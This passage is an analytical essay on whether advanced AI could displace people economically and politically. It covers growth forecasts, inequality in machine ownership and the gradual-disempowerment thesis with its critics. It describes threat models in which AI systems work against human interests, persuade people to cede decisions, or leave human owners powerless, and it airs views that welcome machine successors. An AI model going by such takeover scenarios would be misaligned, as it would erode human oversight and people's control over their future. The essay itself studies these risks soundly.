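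Governments could slow AI by limiting the largest training runs, restricting the data developers may use or requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last for decades across the whole world. Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Smugglers defeated the bans between the 1780s and the 1840s, and Parliament repealed them. The comparison is imperfect because those laws were meant to stop the spread of machines abroad, not their use in Britain. Nuclear power might be a closer parallel, since many countries have restricted it, but Erdil and Besiroglu expect the rewards from AI to be far larger. They think nuclear weapons are the better comparison, because agreements have limited them without stopping their spread.

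Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to block explosive growth. They still conclude that explosive growth this century is only about as likely as not, given AI that can do nearly all human work, because many small risks add up. If five of the objections each had a 10% chance of being decisive and the other four each had a 3% chance, and all were independent, the chance that at least one was decisive would be 48%. They warn that the objections are correlated, which would make the combined chance smaller.

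Their estimate of even odds may be a fair summary of the uncertainty, but it is not a measurement. It is hard to test because, as they acknowledge, it applies growth models to conditions that no economy has experienced. Thorstad (2024) makes a related complaint in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people rests on growth assumptions without enough support.

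### What would close the growth gap

An obstacle that prevents explosive growth need not close the growth gap. To prevent an explosion, it only has to hold world growth below 30% a year. To close the gap, it has to bring the growth of machine quantities down to that of the human population, which is below 1% and falling. Slower population growth may reduce invention, but it also lowers this target. The table gives Erdil and Besiroglu's verdict on each objection, followed by its probable effect on the gap:

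| Objection | Will it block explosive growth? | Effect on the growth gap |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely | Closes it only if very strict and widespread |
| Scarce land, energy or capital | Unlikely | Narrows it, unless machines take these from people |
| Slow automation | Unlikely | Narrows it |
| AI that does not reliably do what people intend | Unlikely | Narrows it where mistakes are costly |
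| Growth that official statistics miss | Unlikely | None |
| Research harder than expected | Very unlikely | Slows better machines more than additional ones |
| Preference for human work | Very unlikely | Protects some jobs, not the human share of quantities |
| No acceleration from earlier technologies | Very unlikely | None, since the gap existed all along |
| Fundamental physical limits | Very unlikely | Closes it eventually |

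Fundamental limits will certainly end growth in physical quantities one day, but probably not soon enough to matter here. Vinding cites a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed that energy use keeps growing by 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century. At that rate, society would need solar panels on all of the Earth's land in a little under 350 years. Long before that, human-made objects could make up 90% of the combined weight of those objects and living things.

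A general slowdown would delay this outcome but not necessarily prevent it. The growth rate of the world economy fell from 5% to 3% in about 50 years, a pace at which it halves every 68 years. If the gap between the growth rates of human-made and living mass, now about 3.5 percentage points, shrank at the same pace, human-made mass would reach 90% of the combined total in about 2120 instead of 2083, and its share would level off at about 97%. Data centres' electricity use grows about nine percentage points a year faster than the rest. With the same slowdown, they would reach half of all electricity use in the late 2080s instead of about 2070.

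A faster decline in growth could still keep machines below half, especially where the boom is recent. The growth of AI computing depends on investors who expect a return, and they could stop buying chips within a year or two if it doesn't come. A fall from 230% growth to 20% would still leave a wide gap. But if purchases only replaced worn-out chips, the number of chips would stop growing, and any remaining gap would depend on how much better each new generation was.

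Task automation shows most clearly how growth can persist without accelerating. Suppose that machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, instead of 1% of the original total. With the same elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited machine output, the economy then grows at a steady 2% a year. People still do 37% of today's tasks after a century and 10% after 230 years. If machines take over 3% of the remaining tasks each year, the economy grows at a steady 6% a year, and machines do 90% of today's tasks within 77 years.

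## Whether a larger machine share displaces people

People could fare well or badly as the machine share rises, whether growth is fast or slow. Someone who loses a job to a machine may find other work, live on dividends from the firm that owns the machine or on government payments, or end up with nothing. How common each outcome becomes depends on who owns the machines and whether governments keep supporting people whose work they no longer need.

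### The horse comparison

The economist Wassily Leontief argued in 1983 that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production, much as tractors had first reduced and then ended the role of horses in farming. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew from about 4 million in 1840 to about 26 million in 1915. By 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors had spread, about 3 million remained on farms.

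For most of this time technology had helped horses. Better ploughs and carriages made each horse more useful, and railways brought more goods for horses to haul to and from stations. A forecaster in 1915 could have pointed to 75 years of rising demand. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading guide to part of Nick Bostrom's book on machine intelligence, summarises his argument that machines could replace human workers as they replaced horses. As in Hanson's model, wages rise while machines help workers and fall once machines can replace them. The guide also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks machines will always complement somebody. He expects people who work well with machines to become extremely rich and employ others as coaches, companions and personal servants.

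Tractors also replaced farm workers, who did much better than the horses. According to Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, agriculture employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and 1% two centuries later. People moved into factories and offices, often to do jobs nobody had imagined before, while horses could do little except pull and carry. Future workers will fare as well as the farm workers did only if people can still do some jobs more cheaply than machines. History is a poor guide to that, because no earlier machine could learn a new job as quickly as a person.

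The comparison with horses is better evidence about wages than about human numbers, because even people with no jobs to move to would differ from horses. Owners decided how many horses to breed, and they had to feed idle ones. Around 1915, feed for horses and mules took up roughly a quarter of American cropland, which farmers could use for other things once the animals were gone. People decide for themselves whether to have children. They can also own property, vote and live on rent or a pension, and their spending keeps most firms in business.

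Horse numbers later recovered. The American Horse Council, an industry group, estimated that there were about 7 million in 2017, most of them kept for riding, shows and racing. The recovery looks larger than it was because the 1960 figure left out horses not kept on farms. Numbers rose because people who could afford horses enjoyed keeping them. This precedent is reassuring only if whoever controls the wealth of a machine economy would also enjoy keeping people around.

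### If people own the machines

Many economists reply that people who lose their wages could live on the income from machines. Suppose an economy produces 100 times as much as today's, machines do 99% of the work, and half the output goes into maintaining and replacing them. If people own all the machines, they have 50 times today's output to spend or invest. If they own only a tenth, they still have five times today's output, although machines or their managers control the rest.

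The distinction between absolute and relative wealth also matters in the debate about whether AI systems should have legal rights. Supporters of letting AI systems own property and make contracts argue that a growing population of AI workers would trade with people and invent things, making people richer even as their share of the world's wealth fell. Opponents doubt that the law would keep protecting people once they were a minority with shrinking influence. They add that people value freedom as well as comfort, and that people with no say over their future would not be free, however rich they were.

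Opponents also fear that AI systems would multiply until there was too little for anyone. Supporters answer that people would eventually do the same, since a human population growing by 1% a year would be more than 10⁴³ times as large after 10,000 years. That is true, but AI systems could reach such limits within decades, which leaves much less time to agree on who should provide for each new person or AI system. According to *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom thinks this rule is decisive. If each new person or AI system receives a share of a common pool, the population grows until resources limit it. If whoever creates a new one has to provide for it, this need not happen.

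The arithmetic of ownership is correct for people as a group, but their total income could rise fivefold while most of them received nothing. A higher income also buys less land if machine companies compete for it. The reply therefore depends on how widely people own the right assets.

### Who owns the machines now

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality grows without limit unless wars, spendthrift heirs or redistribution interrupt it. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), think he was wrong about the past, because when rich people bought more machines, each machine earned less and workers became more valuable. This corrected the growth in inequality. They expect the correction to stop once machines can replace labour. Their prediction is about relative shares. They don't claim that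 everyone else would be poor, and they allow that wages might even be very high.

Company shares are the assets most likely to gain from automation, and their ownership is very unequal. In 2023 the richest 1% of American households held 54% of household-owned public shares, the next 9% held 39%, and the poorer half held 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorest half have about half their wealth in their homes, which Trammell and Patel consider a bad investment for an automated economy. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of the house's value comes from the building or from being near other people, not from the land.

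The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth and everyone held the same mix of assets, the figure for income would rise to 0.75. Trammell and Patel think it could reach 0.95 because shares would gain more than houses. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

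They expect inequality to keep growing from there, because rich people save more of their income and can make investments that others can't. The growth gap formula used for machines and people also applies to groups of owners. The poorer 90% of American households hold 7% of household-owned public shares. If the holdings of the richest 10% grew two percentage points a year faster, the poorer 90% would hold only 1% after about a century. With a gap of half a point, this would take about four centuries. Like Tyler's forecast, the forecast of growing inequality depends on a gap that persists for generations.

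The ownership reply is even weaker for countries that own few machines. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones by importing equipment that made their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that this catch-up growth ends when production no longer needs workers. Selling raw materials would not make up for the loss, because the owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of the world's income.

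That figure also matters for Korinek and Stiglitz's proposal to tax land. In the numerical example based on Korinek's model, a land tax easily compensated workers, but land earned half of all output. If natural resources earn 5%, a tax on them can redistribute at most 5% of output. Trammell and Patel therefore recommend a progressive tax on all capital that countries levy jointly. They admit that this tax would slow growth more than it would today, because people would save less and growth would depend on accumulating machines.

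### Would labour's share really fall to zero?

The economist Brian Albrecht thinks this recommendation depends on capital earning nearly 100% of income, which he considers unlikely. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he accepts that capital's share might reach 60% or 70%. For it to approach 100%, either machines would have to replace people perfectly in everything, or investors would have to find it worthwhile to keep building machines no matter how many already existed.

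He doubts the second because AI equipment quickly becomes obsolete. An investor has to recover the value a machine loses each year and also wants a return of perhaps 3–5% for waiting. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose about 30% of their value a year. At that rate, $100,000 of chips has to earn about $35,000 a year to be worth buying, whereas equipment that loses 5–10% a year has to earn only $10,000 to $15,000. If each additional machine earns less than the last, investors eventually stop buying more, and workers keep part of the income.

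Albrecht argues that a tax on capital hurts workers as long as they still matter to production, because it leaves them with fewer machines to work with and so lowers their wages. This is a serious objection to introducing the tax early, but it gives less reason to think that people won't be displaced. If labour's share fell from 60% to 30%, people who own nothing would need the economy to double to keep the same income. Albrecht also compares steady states in which technology does not change, but better machines could keep raising the return on investment.

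Stratechery questions whether ownership would matter if robots could do everything, since everyone could then have every material thing they want and the remaining problem would be envy. The article also finds it odd to imagine such powerful machines still obeying the property law of 2025. But cheap production does not by itself give anybody a claim on what the machines produce. People without money would get food and housing only if somebody decided to provide them, and a change in property law could remove their claims as easily as create them.

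*Superintelligence 17* quotes a proposal to give everyone some capital before they need it. The government would buy each citizen a varied portfolio of shares at 18 and stop them from selling it for a time. If machines later reduced the value of their work, dividends would make up for the loss. This would spread ownership without the government taking over any companies, but it works only if the portfolio includes the firms that grow.

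### Keeping what one owns

The European aristocracy may have faced a similar problem. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and much of the political power. They were well placed to make the large investments that factories, canals and railways needed, but within 100 to 200 years they were minor figures in most industrial countries.

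The essay gives several reasons to expect the same for human owners of capital. The most valuable assets after a technological revolution may be of a kind that hardly existed before. New firms capture much of the growth, and ordinary investors can't easily buy into them. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Investors also can't tell in advance how much a new business will earn, so they leave part of the gains to whoever runs it, which in future may be an AI system.

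A small difference in growth rates is enough to produce such a decline. Suppose industrial capital starts at 1% of the total and grows by 5% a year, while the value of land grows by 1%. Industrial capital overtakes land after about 115 years. By then the landowners are about three times as rich as at the start, but they have lost their dominant position. Readers of the essay made a similar point about real aristocrats, whose heirs are still rich on average. Others answered that these are the families that kept their property, and that revolutions and land reforms ruined many more.

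People might avoid the aristocrats' mistakes if AI systems invested for them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique on the AI Alignment Forum, relies on this reply, arguing that some people will still own capital when nobody earns wages and that very capable AI can manage it as well as anyone could. One reader of the LessWrong essay imagines an industrial revolution in which many of the industrialists and workers were entirely devoted to enriching the aristocracy, in which case the aristocrats would probably have kept their share. The reply is convincing for people who own capital, provided that their AI systems really do serve them, but nobody has settled the technical question of whether they will.

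Tyler's claim that owners who feel in control will build more machines is only partly right, since owners also consume. If machines yield 20% of their value each year after upkeep, their number can grow by 20% a year when owners reinvest the whole yield, but by only 10% when they spend half of it. Human spending therefore slows the growth of machines, though perhaps not for long. If people or companies that reinvest everything start with a tenth of the capital, and all other owners spend half their yield, the reinvestors will own most of the capital within about 25 years. Trammell and Patel similarly predict that the most patient investors will end up with nearly everything.

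Tyler is more pessimistic about people who own nothing. He expects governments to tax machine companies and pay the unemployed, who would then be "essentially parasites on a machine-driven economy". The companies would look for tax havens, lobby for lower taxes and threaten to leave. In a companion talk, he adds that the people in charge of robot armies are unlikely to be impressed by crowds of unemployed voters. He concludes that people's long-term prospects do not look good.

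Trammell and Patel explain why the threat to leave would become more credible. Owners usually move capital by building new equipment elsewhere, not by shipping the old. If capital earns 5% a year, a country that raises its tax takes about ten years to end up with half as much capital as a similar country that does not. If capital earns 100%, this takes less than a year. Robot factories would also not need a skilled local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere. The country that attracted them might soon outgrow all the others combined and have nothing to fear from sanctions.

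Governments could still support people who don't work. In rich countries they pay pensioners large sums every year, although pensioners produce little for the market. Pensioners vote, and the workers who pay for their pensions have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Owners of machine companies would not have that reason to pay, because they would not expect to need the support. It would therefore depend mainly on voting, and its stability would depend on whether votes still influenced what governments do.

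### Why markets and governments serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that votes may not be enough to preserve people's influence over large institutions. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do so without trying, because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate the influence that comes from being needed because they have never been without it.

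Displacement begins with competition between firms. Firms can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, while an expert takes years to train. They also pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. A company that insists on having people check every decision acts more slowly than its rivals and loses business to them. Students and employers who expect AI to replace workers invest less in human skills, which makes workers easier to replace. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and firms have less reason to make what people want.

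Governments change next, because a state funded mostly by taxes on AI profits no longer needs an educated, productive population for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income. Rulers of such states depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Automation would reduce this dependence further than oil does. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and they can refuse to shoot. Machines that watch the population and break up protests would remove that need.

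Culture could drift in the same direction. Beliefs and customs have so far needed living people to pass them on, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss most of what people read could keep such an ideology going. They could also persuade people to hand over more decisions to AI.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of the three systems to correct another only moves the problem. For instance, if governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend entirely on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies that profit from automation could also spend part of their growing wealth on lobbying against the tax.

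Rentier states are the best evidence for this account, but not all of them fit it. Norway was a democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of income. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs them as workers, soldiers and officials. The prediction goes well beyond the cases that inspired it, because no country has yet stopped needing its citizens in all of these ways at once.

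### Criticisms of gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls the economic part of the argument unconvincing as stated, because people would still own capital. It takes more seriously a version in which AI systems do not seek power but serve people's interests somewhat unreliably, though it considers even this only perhaps plausible. In an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, another critic expects power to end up with a few people or with AI systems that plainly work against human interests, and thinks the complete disempowerment of everyone is less likely. For most people, the difference between these outcomes might be small.

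Much of the disagreement is about whom AI systems would obey. If each one faithfully served an individual, its owner could ask it whether a proposed law or business plan would leave people powerless, and oppose the proposal if so. But companies and ministries deploy most AI systems, and an organisation can pursue interests that none of its staff or shareholders would choose. Human owners might then remain owners in name but lose their influence. British tax officials still collect money in the King's name, although he has no say in how much they collect or how it is spent. However, English kings lost their power less gently than this comparison suggests, largely through civil war and revolution, and everyone involved could see what was at stake.

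Jedlička expects people to notice this time too. He points out that people act on what they believe is coming. For example, customers who fear that a sound bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Widespread fear of AI could therefore start a political conflict while people still have jobs to strike from and votes that matter. He also cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people may decide not to walk through.

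Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection. They think firms and countries that hold back will lose to those that do not, so one country's refusal would achieve little. Whether resistance could still work depends on timing. It is most effective while employers and governments still need people, but that is also when the harm is hardest to see.

Trammell and Patel offer a different defence of democracy. They argue that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed, and that new technology may give many people that ability, for instance through engineered viruses. They suggest that societies could deliberately keep power spread out, just as people whose work no longer keeps them fit go to the gym. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied beneath their essay that such weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a government that runs on machines. A government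 that feared its citizens' viruses would also have a reason to want fewer citizens or to watch them more closely. This reply seems right. Unlike going to the gym, keeping power spread out also requires the agreement of those who already hold it.

### Do machines need human customers?

A simpler argument against displacement is that companies would go bankrupt without people to buy their products. This is nearly true today, since household consumption makes up about two thirds of American spending and firms invest mostly to meet future household demand. Albrecht uses a version of this idea when he argues that the return on capital must fall as capital accumulates, because consumers will pay less for the trillionth semiconductor than for the first.

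Korinek argues that an economy can run without human demand, since the machines in his model use the output themselves. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible economy of this kind, in which nearly all activity goes into building computers and running calculations that serve no human purpose. A mine could sell ore to a steelworks, which sells steel to a robot factory, which sells robots back to the mine. Each company has a customer, and all three can grow as long as there is ore and energy.

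Such an economy needs someone to keep reinvesting for its own sake, or some rule that requires it. A company could do this if its managers or AI systems aimed only at growth. So could a state preparing for war, or rich people who want the largest possible fortune. Nothing in economics rules this out, but nobody has observed it on a large scale. Company owners usually want to spend some of their money eventually.

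Firms' need for customers would protect few people, even if it were permanent, because firms can sell to the rich. If the richest tenth of households received nearly all income, firms could prosper by selling them mansions and yachts, and the other nine tenths would have little influence as consumers. Customers matter to firms because of their money, so the protection people get from being customers depends on how ownership is distributed.

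### Could people dwindle without being harmed?

Tyler's peaceful version of the takeover depends on people having fewer children in societies rich in culture and technology. He thinks people might eventually die out this way.

Low birth rates would take centuries to shrink the human population to almost nothing. Without migration, a population stays the same size in the long run if women have about 2.1 children each. If the world's population peaks at 10.3 billion, as the United Nations expects, and women everywhere then have 1.2 children on average, close to Japan's recent rate, fewer than a million people would be left after about 500 years, assuming 30 years to a generation. At 1.5 children per woman, it would take more than 800 years. Most forecasts of a machine majority give much earlier dates, so low birth rates would account for little of the machine share.

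Groups that have many children would also come to dominate a shrinking population. The Amish, a Christian community in North America that avoids much modern technology, number about 400,000 and have doubled roughly every 20 years. If they kept this up, there would be a billion of them in about 225 years. Their growth may well slow, since land could run short and their children might choose smaller families. But the population would die out only if every such group changed its habits, and Tyler gives no reason to expect that.

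Trammell and Patel think the effect of large families depends on inequality. If a few investors own nearly everything, families with many children divide a small inheritance among more heirs and become poorer. If governments limit inequality, for instance by giving each child an equal income, these families make up a growing share of the population. Payments that protect people from displacement could therefore also increase the number of people.

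Whether a population decline harms anyone depends on why it happens. Suppose the population halves because people prefer to have fewer children, while their total wealth stays the same. Each person then has twice as much on average. The machine share has risen, yet nobody has lost work, income or resources against their will. But if people have fewer children because machines have bid up the price of housing or cut their wages, the same decline is a sign of displacement. Birth rates alone can't distinguish these cases. One would also have to know how many children people want and what stops them from having more.

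Some people would regret even a voluntary decline in population, because they want humanity to continue. Others care only about the people who actually live, and would not consider a small, contented last generation a tragedy. More accurate data on birth rates would not settle this disagreement.

### Those who would welcome the change

Some writers on AI think that machines should take over the economy. J. Storrs Hall, writing for the Foresight Institute, which promotes research on advanced technology, says that people should not try to prevent it. He sees no reason why humanity shouldn't build machines to do the hard work, then enjoy the wealth and spend its time deciding what needs doing. He thinks unemployment is a problem only because societies are applying an economic system to a situation completely different from the one it suits. He expected computers to take office workers' jobs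 for a while before robots became cheap enough to replace manual workers. The recent fall in hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI fits that prediction.

Hall wants much the same world as Kulveit and colleagues, one in which people direct the machines and share the benefits. They disagree mainly about whether people would still decide what needs doing. This is a question of fact, but the evidence may arrive too late to be useful. Hall asks how to get from the present system to one that suits robots, but leaves the question open.

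People who accept the same forecast can still disagree about how to judge it. In the discussion beneath *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, one reader agrees that people will probably lose their dominant position but does not think this has to be bad. Parents willingly leave the world to their children, and people could come to see advanced AI systems the same way. The reader adds that many aristocrats gained individually from industry and later cared less about the power of their class. Another reader replies that one can make any defeat look good by deciding to value whoever wins, and asks whether the winners would care about people in return.

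Part of this exchange is about values, namely whether human control matters in itself or only as a way to make lives go well. But the comparison with children also depends on facts. Parents can expect their children to resemble them and usually to care about them, while nobody knows whether advanced AI systems will have experiences or care about anyone. Somebody who would happily leave the world to conscious and kind successors could still object to leaving it to machines that feel nothing.

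Someone can also accept successors and still object to some ways of getting them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi grants that a future beyond human control could still be good for people and what they value, but he thinks this would be very hard to arrange, and harder still if people lost control unintentionally. People who welcome the change can therefore agree with those who fear it that it should happen only if people knowingly choose it while they can still refuse.
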